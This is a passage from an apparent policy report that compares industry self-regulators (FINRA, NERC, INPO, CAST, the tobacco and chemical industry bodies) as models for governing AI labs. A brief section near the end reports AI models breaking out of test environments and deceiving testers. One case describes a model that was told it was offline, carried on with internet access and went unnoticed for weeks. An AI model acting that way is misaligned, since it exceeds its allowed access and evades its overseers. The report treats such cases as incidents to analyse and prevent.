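FINRA admits brokers to the industry and can bar them, so these results reflect badly on it. They do not show that a government agency would have done better, since the study includes no comparable market without a self-regulator. The research was possible only because FINRA makes firms report misconduct and then puts the reports online. A similar study of AI labs would be much harder, because public databases such as the AI Incident Database rely mainly on press reports, and labs do not have to report to them.

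Rule 4111 was partly an answer to this problem, and critics of FINRA often cite its slow start. Rozen (2024), in *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*, reported that no firm had been labeled restricted on BrokerCheck nine months after the label became available. SLCG Economic Consulting had searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones. Kahn reports that there were still no labeled firms after the full first year, and that SLCG had identified at least 13 brokerages that deserved the label, judging by public information on complaints, regulatory cases and ties to expelled firms.

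FINRA's spokesperson told Rozen that its evaluation of firms was "ongoing", but declined to say whether it had restricted anyone. A better defence, which the spokesperson did not make, is that a rule may need few penalties if fear of it makes firms behave better. Firms had dismissed brokers with bad records to stay below the thresholds, and a lawyer for several firms said most of his clients had done everything they could to avoid getting close.

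The 13 candidates could also include firms that FINRA had good reason to spare. FINRA's staff can remove duplicate complaints and matters unrelated to sales, and they know which firms have used the staff-cutting exit, while outsiders have only the public record. SLCG Economic Consulting also earns money from securities lawsuits, though it works for brokerages as well as for people suing them.

Even so, it is hard to believe that all 13 had a good excuse. FINRA could have settled the matter without identifying any firm by publishing how many firms met the thresholds, how many escaped by dismissing brokers and how many it let off after a meeting.

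The rule was unlikely to affect the biggest brokerages. When FINRA tested its criteria on 2019 data, 45 firms met them, of which 40 were small, five were mid-sized and none was large. Kahn writes that whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major companies such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules properly.

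Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has repeatedly accused FINRA of regulatory capture, meaning that it serves the brokerages that fund it more than the investors it is supposed to protect. Lawmakers from both parties have criticised FINRA in recent years. FINRA generally answers that it bases each fine on the facts of the case and its published guidelines. It adds that the SEC examines its budget, governance and pay, and that the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits the SEC's supervision.

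The enforcement figures do not fully support either side. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 a year earlier, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Enforcement actions have fallen steadily for a decade, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026), but FINRA's operating expenses grew by about a third between 2021 and 2025. Fewer cases could mean that firms behave better, that there are fewer firms, or that FINRA has become more lenient, and the totals do not show which.

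Eversheds Sutherland put FINRA's fines, restitution and returned profits for 2025 at $154 million, but FINRA's own figures for the three add up to about $95 million. The two may be counting restitution differently. Any judgment of FINRA based on how much it makes firms pay will therefore depend on which count is used.

### *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*

Some brokers think FINRA has too much power. Alpine Securities, a firm in Salt Lake City, has tried since 2022 to have FINRA's structure declared unconstitutional.

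FINRA charged Alpine in 2019 with imposing unreasonable fees and misusing customers' money. In March 2022 a hearing panel found against the firm and ordered it to stop the violations and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine sued that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel Alpine, saying the firm had broken the order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in improper fees and commissions.

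Alpine's lawyers argued that if FINRA is part of the government, the Constitution requires the president or another proper authority to appoint its officers, which nobody has done. If FINRA is private, they argued, Congress cannot let it use government power without a public agency in control.

The second argument partly succeeded. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. All three judges agreed on that but split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority, as Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) explains. SEC review after an expulsion could come too late, because a brokerage that has had to close for several months may have no customers left even if the SEC overturns the decision.

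Alpine sought a broader ruling from the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case on 2 June 2025. The denial left FINRA's structure intact but did not rule out future challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The same day, FINRA filed a rule change to give firms facing certain sanctions more time to seek SEC review, as Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) reported.

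The remaining questions went back to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the case on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims. She held that FINRA is a private organisation, so the president does not have to appoint its officers, and that its powers are lawful because the SEC can change its rules and review its decisions. The eighth claim was that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial. Howell said she had no jurisdiction over it and that Alpine would have to take it directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

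Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The SEC reviews a record that FINRA has compiled under procedures that give the accused fewer chances to present evidence than a court would. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, criticized the ruling in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*, arguing that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" if that record is incomplete.

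Alpine took its separate appeal against the original penalties to the SEC in April 2025. By then FINRA's appeals council had ordered the firm's expulsion and reduced the restitution to about $803,000, according to FINRA (2025).

The jury question may be the most dangerous one for FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court restricted the SEC's use of in-house judges in fraud cases, and brokers now want the same protection against FINRA. In June 2026 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled against a firm's owner who said FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. But InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reported that the judges also raised doubts about the lack of a jury. A month later the Washington Legal Foundation asked the D.C. Circuit to void a different FINRA penalty because of how FINRA chooses its hearing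 officers, according to WLF's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026).

So far the courts have upheld FINRA largely because a federal agency supervises it. A self-regulator with the power to close a company needs an agency that can stop it in time. But if Alpine did go on overcharging after the order, its customers lost money during every month of review. A purely voluntary body, such as the Authority that three AI labs are planning, avoids the constitutional problem because it has no government power to misuse.

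### Electricity: from voluntary standards to binding ones

American power companies founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout cut off power to some 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. They hoped to prevent another blackout without new federal regulation. Engineers from the companies wrote standards for running the grid, including how much spare capacity to keep and how quickly to respond when a line fails. NERC could check whether companies followed the standards, but its only way to enforce them was to embarrass companies that did not.

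The system worked tolerably while most utilities were local monopolies. They rarely competed, and their regulators generally let them recover the cost of precautions from customers. In the 1990s federal policy opened wholesale electricity to competition, and a company that spent money on reliability could now lose business to one that spent less. NERC itself concluded that voluntary standards would no longer be enough, and from the late 1990s it asked Congress to make them binding. Reliability bills failed for years, usually because they were part of larger energy packages that failed for other reasons.

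On 14 August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Three of its high-voltage lines then sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. The control room staff did not realise what was happening and did not warn neighbouring grid operators in time. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

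A joint US-Canadian task force reported the following April that FirstEnergy and other organisations had broken several of NERC's standards, but nobody could fine them. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for companies that broke them.

In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress told FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the whole industry, and FERC chose NERC in July 2006. The SEC is therefore not the only agency with such a role, though Kahn had supposed it was.

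The technical rules came from NERC rather than the law. NERC submitted 107 standards, most based on its voluntary ones, and in March 2007 FERC approved 83. FERC wanted more information before ruling on the others. The approved standards became binding on 18 June 2007, less than two years after the president signed the law. A company that broke one could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. After a blackout in Florida in February 2008, the utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million in a settlement with FERC and NERC.

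FERC has less control over NERC's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. The SEC can rewrite a FINRA rule itself. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but NERC drafts the text and the industry votes on it. This leaves the technical work to engineers, but it also lets companies slow down a standard they dislike. NERC's trustees, who have no ties to the industry, make the final decision before a standard goes to FERC.

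### Why the change was possible

The blackout gave Congress a reason to act, but without NERC's earlier work it would probably have led only to hearings. After 35 years of voluntary work, NERC had written standards, regional bodies that already checked compliance, and engineers who understood both, so Congress only had to give the standards legal force. If FERC had started from nothing, it would have needed years to write the rules, and the public would have lost interest by then.

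The industry's support mattered just as much. Power companies share one network, so one company's carelessness can cause blackouts for its neighbours. Careful companies wanted a way to force the others to comply, which NERC could not provide without a law. AI labs have a weaker version of this motive, because one lab's accident does not shut down another's models, though it may lead to regulation of them all.

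The investigators could also say exactly which standards the companies had broken. If NERC's rules had been vague promises to operate safely, FirstEnergy could have claimed it had kept them. Because the rules were specific, the task force could show that they were sound and that the problem was the lack of penalties. That is a reason to write precise standards even while nobody can enforce them.

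NERC can write mandatory standards, but it was slow to do so for cold weather. After a cold spell froze equipment at power plants in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, FERC and NERC jointly recommended that plants prepare for winter. NERC turned the advice into a voluntary guideline. Ten years later, a worse storm froze plants across Texas again. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and over 200 people died. NERC then wrote mandatory standards, the first of which took effect in April 2023.

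## Nuclear power and aviation: companies that share safety data

Unlike NERC, which can fine power companies, two widely admired safety bodies in American industry have no power to issue fines. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and rates nuclear plants. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), airlines, aircraft makers, unions and government agencies study accidents and agree on remedies. Both rely on companies telling their competitors what went wrong, and an AI commission without legal powers would have to do the same.

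### Inspectors from other plants

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the cooling water. Little radiation escaped, but the accident damaged public trust in nuclear plants across the country. Utilities began to ask whether they were choosing and training their operators properly, according to an early National Academies account. By the end of the year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

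Bill Lee of Duke Power, who helped lead the industry's response, later said the utilities had learned that following the regulations did not necessarily make a plant safe. He said they had also learned that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (quoted by NEI, the industry's trade association, 1999).

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some members work at other utilities' plants, so they know where a tired crew is likely to take shortcuts. The team watches people work and compares what it sees with INPO's written objectives. Notes from a December 1985 inspection survive because Austin (1988), the utility's president, later sent them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. One objective was that managers monitor the plant's work to improve it. The inspectors found that managers were not involved enough from day to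 day, and recommended that they watch the operators and maintenance crews more often.

INPO then rates the plant. At that time, the scale ran from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all its member companies at a yearly conference. The head of a badly rated plant has to sit among people whose own plants could suffer if his has an accident. The conference is still held, and NRC chairman David Wright spoke there in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

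A bad rating also costs a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. In the 1980s the insurer made access to INPO's reports a condition of insurance. The blogger Devanney argues that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

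Devanney traces the whole arrangement to the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. He calls this a "suicide pact" that made the utilities police one another. In 1979, however, the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, less than a utility could lose in a few weeks with a reactor out of service. Congress did not raise the cap to $63 million until 1988. When the utilities founded INPO, they probably worried less about the contribution than about another accident closing their plants.

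The NRC could do that. In the late 1980s, it listed nine reactors at five plants that had shut down and needed its approval to restart. Two were at Peach Bottom, the Pennsylvania plant in Austin's papers.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

Peach Bottom is the best-known example of INPO's pressure working, and it took more than three years. In a private letter on 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant.

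In December 1984, INPO found clear signs of decline at the plant and told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer in person. It returned a year later, earlier than usual, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate warned Everett that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". At the meeting that followed, the company's managers were so defensive that Pate wrote to Everett again. In April 1986, Pate met the two executives privately about an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the reactor.

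The NRC had reached much the same view. Its June 1986 report described sloppy work and complacency, and its chairman met privately with Everett in November. But INPO had inspected the plant again in October, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to sit with the operators and make them more professional. The engineers found operators asleep on duty. They told the company's managers, who did not solve the problem, and then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. INPO had to argue with the company before it could see the records of the internal investigation. Witnesses had described rubber-band fights, video games and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. Pate's history doesn't mention any INPO inspector catching someone asleep, perhaps because operators stayed awake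 during inspections.

The company blamed the operators. Pate told a committee of the board in August that management's basic approach had not changed and probably would not. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that in September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give". INPO returned the plant's rating to 5 the same month. When INPO's team presented more bad news in October, Everett asked its members, in effect, whether they realised the company had just reorganised.

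In January 1988 Pate wrote to the executives' superiors. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but held senior management responsible, and he said that moving the same managers into new positions would not help. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. By the end of the month Austin had accepted full responsibility on management's behalf and reported hiring 29 people from outside the company. He and Everett left in 1988, and the first reactor restarted in the spring of 1989.

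INPO deserves credit for insisting that the trouble began at the top. Replacing the operators would have been cheaper, and the company had tried to do only that. But for more than two years the warnings, the worst possible rating and the embarrassment in front of other chief executives had not been enough. The NRC's fines had not been enough either. They totaled $485,000 between 1983 and 1987, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. When Pate's letter arrived, the company's plant had already earned nothing for nine months.

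### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

American reactors have run far better since 1979. They produced 58% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 92% in 2002, according to industry figures in Electricity Forum's *25 years after Three Mile Island, concerns linger*. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009 that radiation from a commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in more than 50 years. That record is weak evidence of INPO's effect, because it includes two decades before INPO existed.

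In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, Rees gives INPO much of the credit. He describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and presents INPO as a powerful force for change afterwards. But several other things changed at the same time. The NRC tightened its rules and demanded costly alterations, which also kept many plants idle around 1980 and made the starting figure look worse. Operators gained experience. In the 1990s competition rewarded owners who kept their plants running, and specialist companies bought reactors from utilities that ran them badly. Some poor performers closed for good, including Rancho Seco in California, which had been on the NRC's list. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members.

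High output does not guarantee safety, either. Jim Riccio of Greenpeace complained that owners were running plants "to the verge of breakdown". A plant that often breaks down cannot reach 92%, so the figure is mostly good news, but an owner can also raise output by putting off an inspection. FirstEnergy, whose overgrown trees set off the 2003 blackout, put off an inspection at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, with the NRC's permission. When workers finally examined the reactor early in 2002, they found that acid had eaten a hole almost through its steel lid, which INPO had not caught.

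### From a crash to a checklist

Aviation had a scare like Three Mile Island in the mid-1990s. From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people, according to Robert Matthews, a government analyst who took part in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and wrote its history for AeroSafety World (2007). A White House commission responded in February 1997 by setting a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years.

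The industry had started a month earlier. In *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, Bozin, who worked for the airlines' trade association, recalls that it joined Boeing and the largest pilots' union in setting up a group that at first deliberately left the government out. The group published its priorities in December 1997. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced its own the following April, and the two lists closely matched. Bozin says this was no coincidence. The two sides merged their work in 1998 as CAST, with one chair from industry and one from government.

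Each CAST member sends someone senior enough to commit the organisation to action. CAST cannot force members to act, but it expects them all to support a measure once they have agreed on it. Members can share sensitive data in confidence because nobody may pass it on without the owner's consent.

CAST began by sorting a decade of American accidents by type. It picked the three types that killed the most people: flying a working aircraft into the ground, losing control in flight, and accidents during approach and landing. The first team of analysts studied ten well-documented crashes of the first type from several countries. For each crash, they wrote out the chain of events, marked everything someone had done wrong or failed to do, and listed possible remedies for each problem. They scored each of the 106 remedies by how well it would have worked.

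A second team then considered whether each remedy could be built, paid for, fitted into daily operations and finished on time, whether it needed a long regulatory process, and whether the public would accept it. The remedies judged practical became eight projects, each with a plan stating who would do what, by when and at what cost. The same process for loss of control produced 292 possible remedies, which the team reduced to three groups of projects covering aircraft design, procedures and training.

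A permanent group of analysts weighted each past accident by severity and estimated how much of the total risk each project would remove. CAST then dropped the projects that cost a lot and would remove little risk. By October 2007 it had 65 projects, 40 of them complete. It expected to spend $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million a year in accident costs. Those are CAST's own estimates, but even if the savings were several times too high, the programme would still have paid for itself.

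As crashes became rare, the analysts turned to flights that had landed safely. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that US Airways found from its flight recorders that many of its planes were approaching Charlotte too fast and too steeply, and that the FAA changed the approach. In another case, pooled data showed that the system warning pilots of high ground often went off when there was no danger, so crews were learning to ignore it. CAST agreed on two remedies, and false alarms fell, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

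### The fall of 83%

CAST missed the goal as the government had defined it. The FAA's *Goal Descriptions* measured fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, averaged over three years and compared with 1994 to 1996. The target for 2007 was 0.010, and the preliminary result was 0.022. The Transportation Department's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* listed the target as missed and reported a 63% fall in accidents. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported 65%, but the rates published with each percentage imply a fall of about 56%.

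In 2009 CAST won the Collier Trophy, one of aviation's highest honours. According to NASA, the nomination said that risk had fallen by 83%. The FAA has since given the same figure for the fall in "fatality risk" from 1998 to 2008.

Fatality risk, the newer measure, adds up the share of people aboard who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights, according to CAST's slides in ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview*. A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1, and so do two crashes that each kill half. A 1998 accident in Memphis, in which a propeller struck one person, hardly counts under this measure, but under the original one it counted as much as the loss of an airliner off California in 2000 with all 88 people aboard. *Safer Skies*, from the pilots' union ALPA, lists both accidents.

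| Reported fall | What fell | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | Fatal accidents | Transportation Department |
| 65% | Rate of fatal accidents | Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |
| 73% | Risk that CAST's projects had removed, by CAST's estimate | AeroSafety World |
| 83% | Fatality risk | FAA |

The new measure is closer to what passengers care about. CAST also had an obvious reason to like it, because deaths had fallen faster than accidents. The Transportation Department's averages show that accidents fell from six a year to two, while deaths fell 89%, from 266 a year to 28.

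Neither the FAA's nor NASA's account of the nomination shows how the 83% was calculated. It could describe the actual record, or it could be an update of the earlier 73%, which came from CAST's model of how much its own projects should help. The dates are also puzzling, because US airlines had almost no deaths in 1998, so the starting point must be an average that includes earlier years. 2008 was an exceptionally safe year to end on. The FAA's *FY09 Portfolio of Goals* gives 0.42 deaths per 100 million people aboard, against a target of 8.7. In February 2009, an airliner crashed near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board.

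Data from longer periods still suggest that the figure is about right. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) counted 77 serious accidents from 1987 to 2000, with deaths equal to 43.9 planeloads. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents and 13.9 planeloads. Before adjusting for changes in traffic, accidents per year fell by about half and planeloads of deaths per year by about four-fifths.

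It is unclear how much of this improvement CAST caused. The FAA also credits new aircraft and regulations. Worldwide, the risk of dying fell from one in 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in the following decade, according to MIT News, and MIT's *Study* finds that it has halved about every ten years since the late 1960s. On that trend, American flying would probably have become about twice as safe without CAST. The 83% fall in risk made it nearly six times as safe. CAST could explain much of the difference, although luck matters when a single crash can change a year's figures. The worldwide trend is also an imperfect comparison, because China and other countries adopted many of CAST's measures.

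In *Aviation Safety* (2000), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out that CAST's early work addressed only problems that had already caused accidents. Those problems had caused more than three-quarters of recent fatal accidents. Collecting reports of near misses was meant to identify other dangers before they caused accidents, but it works only if someone acts on the reports. Safety investigators counted more than 15,000 incidents involving airliners and helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport in the years before January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reported in November that safety gaps remained.

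### Do AI labs fear one another's accidents?

A plane crash makes people nervous about flying in general, and a meltdown threatens every reactor's future. AI labs have some of the same fear that one company's accident will hurt the others. When several labs disclosed break-ins in the summer of 2026, the government responded with the White House accord, which also covered companies that had disclosed nothing.

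But a lab's accident can also help its rivals, because a business can often switch AI models in a day. People in Philadelphia could not switch to another nuclear plant in 1987. The labs and their suppliers also disagree about what the dangers are, as the gap between Amodei and Huang shows. Utility executives did not have to settle that kind of disagreement in 1979, because a reactor core had just partly melted.

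No lab has to pay for a rival's accident, either. The labs could change this by forming a mutual insurer that charged all its members after any member's accident and required them to share their inspection reports. This would probably do more to make them watch each other than another promise to cooperate. Premiums would be hard to set because there have been so few AI accidents, but the nuclear utilities also had only one major accident to go on when they started.

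### What would count as a near miss?

AI labs have plenty of records, and CAST's method would suit the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own. Analysts from several labs could list the steps in each break-in: the mistake that left a test connected to the internet, the instruction telling the model it was offline, the model's decision to carry on, and the weeks when nobody noticed. They could then score each remedy by how many break-ins it would have prevented. Checking the test environment before every run would presumably score well.

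Analysts would find it harder to judge which incidents matter most in AI than in aviation. Airlines worry about unstable approaches because they played a part in two-thirds of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents studied. There is no comparable set of AI catastrophes, so analysts could not say whether a model deceiving a tester is a minor fault or the start of something much worse. AI also changes faster than aircraft do. Bozin noted in the late 1990s that many of the planes that would be flying in 2007 already existed, so a fix for an old fault would stay useful for years. A fix for one AI model may not suit its successor a few months later.

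The example of aviation supports the Frontier Model Forum's case for keeping voluntary sharing separate from official incident reports. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA finalised an order in October 2026 that generally protects safety information from public disclosure when members of CAST and similar groups volunteer it. The FAA had argued in its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) that companies would otherwise hold back information. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.

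However, secrecy does less harm to the public in aviation than it would in AI. An airline cannot hide a crash, and federal investigators publish what they find. But even the victim can miss a break-in by an AI model, as Anthropic's cases showed. A confidential channel between labs would therefore need to be paired with a duty to report actual break-ins publicly, which the Forum's distinction allows.

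### Who could shut down an AI lab?

INPO and CAST are both voluntary, but each works alongside a regulator that can close a plant or ground an airline. FAA inspectors can also watch an airline more closely if it has not considered a risk that CAST identified. When a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil in 2010, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

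The US government has no such agency for AI, since CAISI can only test models. The government can still act against a lab, as its export-control order against Anthropic showed, but a lab could not be sure that improving its safety practices would prevent another order. Amodei's proposed agency could stop a release only for defined risks.

David Sacks's warning about queues applies to an agency that must approve every model in advance. An agency that intervenes only when it has evidence of a problem need not create queues. The NRC, for example, closed Peach Bottom because it had evidence that the operators were asleep.

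Six contractors provided the evidence. The company had failed to act on their warnings, but they could go to an agency with the power to close the plant. An outside tester who finds an AI lab ignoring its own precautions has usually signed a non-disclosure agreement, and even if the tester told CAISI, CAISI could not order the lab to stop.

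## Tobacco, chemicals and offshore oil: industry bodies that fell short

INPO's members badly wanted to avoid another meltdown, and a federal agency could close a plant that ignored INPO's inspectors. Cigarette makers, chemical companies and offshore drillers also set up bodies to deal with the dangers of their businesses, but these worked less well. The cigarette makers' research committee misled the public about a danger the companies understood. The chemical industry's programme let members with poor records benefit from its reputation without cleaning up. The oil industry put its safety centre under a lobby group, against the advice of a presidential commission.

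### The cigarette makers promise to investigate

In December 1953 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York, seeking a response to research linking cigarettes with lung cancer. They decided to set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. John Hill, the firm's head, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and that they could use it to sow doubt, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

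The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement, which ran in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in an archive of industry papers.

In the text, which PBS reproduces, the companies promised to help pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would direct the work, and scientists with no interest in the cigarette industry would sit on an advisory board. The companies promised more outside scrutiny than the three AI labs are known to have promised for their Authority.

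The advertisement opened by mentioning "experiments with mice" and calling the link between smoking and cancer a "theory". By then researchers had published at least five studies of smoking and disease in people, as well as work on the cancer-causing substances in tobacco smoke.

### Who ran the committee and chose the research

The companies paid Hill & Knowlton to protect their reputation, and the firm also ran the committee day to day, from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. In 1954 the committee hired Robert Hockett as its associate scientific director. He had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, which paid for research that supported the industry's position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

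The industry's committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, the year the US Surgeon General published a report on the dangers of smoking, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. It still had its board of outside scientists, but during the 1970s and 1980s the companies' lawyers bypassed the board and made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organisations. They favoured scientists whose work might help defend the companies in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994), which drew on papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson.

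### How sound research can mislead

A body like this can mislead people even if every study it funds is honest. Suppose the board pays a university laboratory to study how healthy cells become cancerous. The laboratory may publish useful results without ever testing a cigarette. The industry can then truthfully say that it is spending millions on cancer research and that scientists are still looking for the causes of the disease. A smoker who reads this will probably conclude that nobody yet knows whether cigarettes cause cancer.

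The special projects could distort the evidence in a different way. If lawyers look for scientists who already doubt that smoking is dangerous and pay only them, those scientists will publish more than they otherwise would. Even if they all believe what they write, a reader who counts the papers on each side will get a false idea of what most scientists think.

More money would have made both problems worse. To judge such a body, it helps to ask whether it has studied the question that could hurt its sponsors most, and whether its public statements match other scientists' findings. A reader can't judge it by the amount or quality of the research it funds.

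The government also trusted the industry's expertise, and the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco company representatives to join the group planning its work on a less hazardous cigarette. It assumed that the manufacturers wanted safer cigarettes and knew things about the product that its own staff did not. The second assumption was surely right, and it is the main argument for letting AI labs report on their own risks. But the companies' knowledge could help the government only if they shared it honestly.

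### What the companies knew, and what the court found

Whistleblowers and lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, these documents showed that the industry knew that smoking and second-hand smoke were dangerous and that nicotine was addictive, and tried to hide it. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and two other industry bodies.

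The Justice Department sued the companies the following year. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the cigarette makers had broken the law against racketeering, which covers organised fraud. She called the committee a "sophisticated public relations apparatus" for denying the harms of smoking, and said the companies had kept up a false "controversy" over the science for half a century.

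Kessler wrote that the defendants had sold a deadly product "with zeal, with deception" and had cared only about their profits. She especially criticized the lawyers, who she said had "played an absolutely central role" in the fraud (CNNMoney, 2006). The defendants included the Council itself. One cigarette maker, Liggett, escaped the ruling.

The penalties were light. Kessler said an earlier appeals court decision had limited the penalties she could impose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She did forbid the companies to rebuild the dissolved bodies in form or function. In 2009 an appeals court upheld her finding of liability and almost all of her remedies, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, which ended the dispute 56 years after the companies made the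 promises at issue.

Cigarette makers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to protect themselves. They promised to study whether smoking harms health, a question that published research had already answered fairly clearly. The committee never served the public, so "regulatory capture" is the wrong term for what happened.

### Responsible Care and its velvet glove

The chemical industry also acted because the public had stopped trusting it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Unless they lived near a plant, people did not distinguish one company from another, so even a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. According to the National Academies account of such programmes, trade associations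 have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred recommended practices between them. The codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and protecting employees.

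The codes set out what a company should do but not what it had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. A company could meet this by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

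To test how seriously members took the programme, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies it required companies to make public. Only 58% of the plants responded, and 17% of those answered every question, which is about one plant in ten overall. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the campaigners tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give them the information. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), which recounts both tests, notes that the reviews were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations.

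### Why a dirty company would join

A company free-rides when it enjoys a benefit that others pay for. In the chemical industry, that benefit was a better reputation, which every company would share. A company that spent nothing on reducing pollution could still gain if its competitors spent enough to impress the public.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two related problems that economists call adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that the worst companies have the most reason to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Moral hazard means that a company can stop trying once it has joined, since nobody checks. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen. After an accident, a company could also point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

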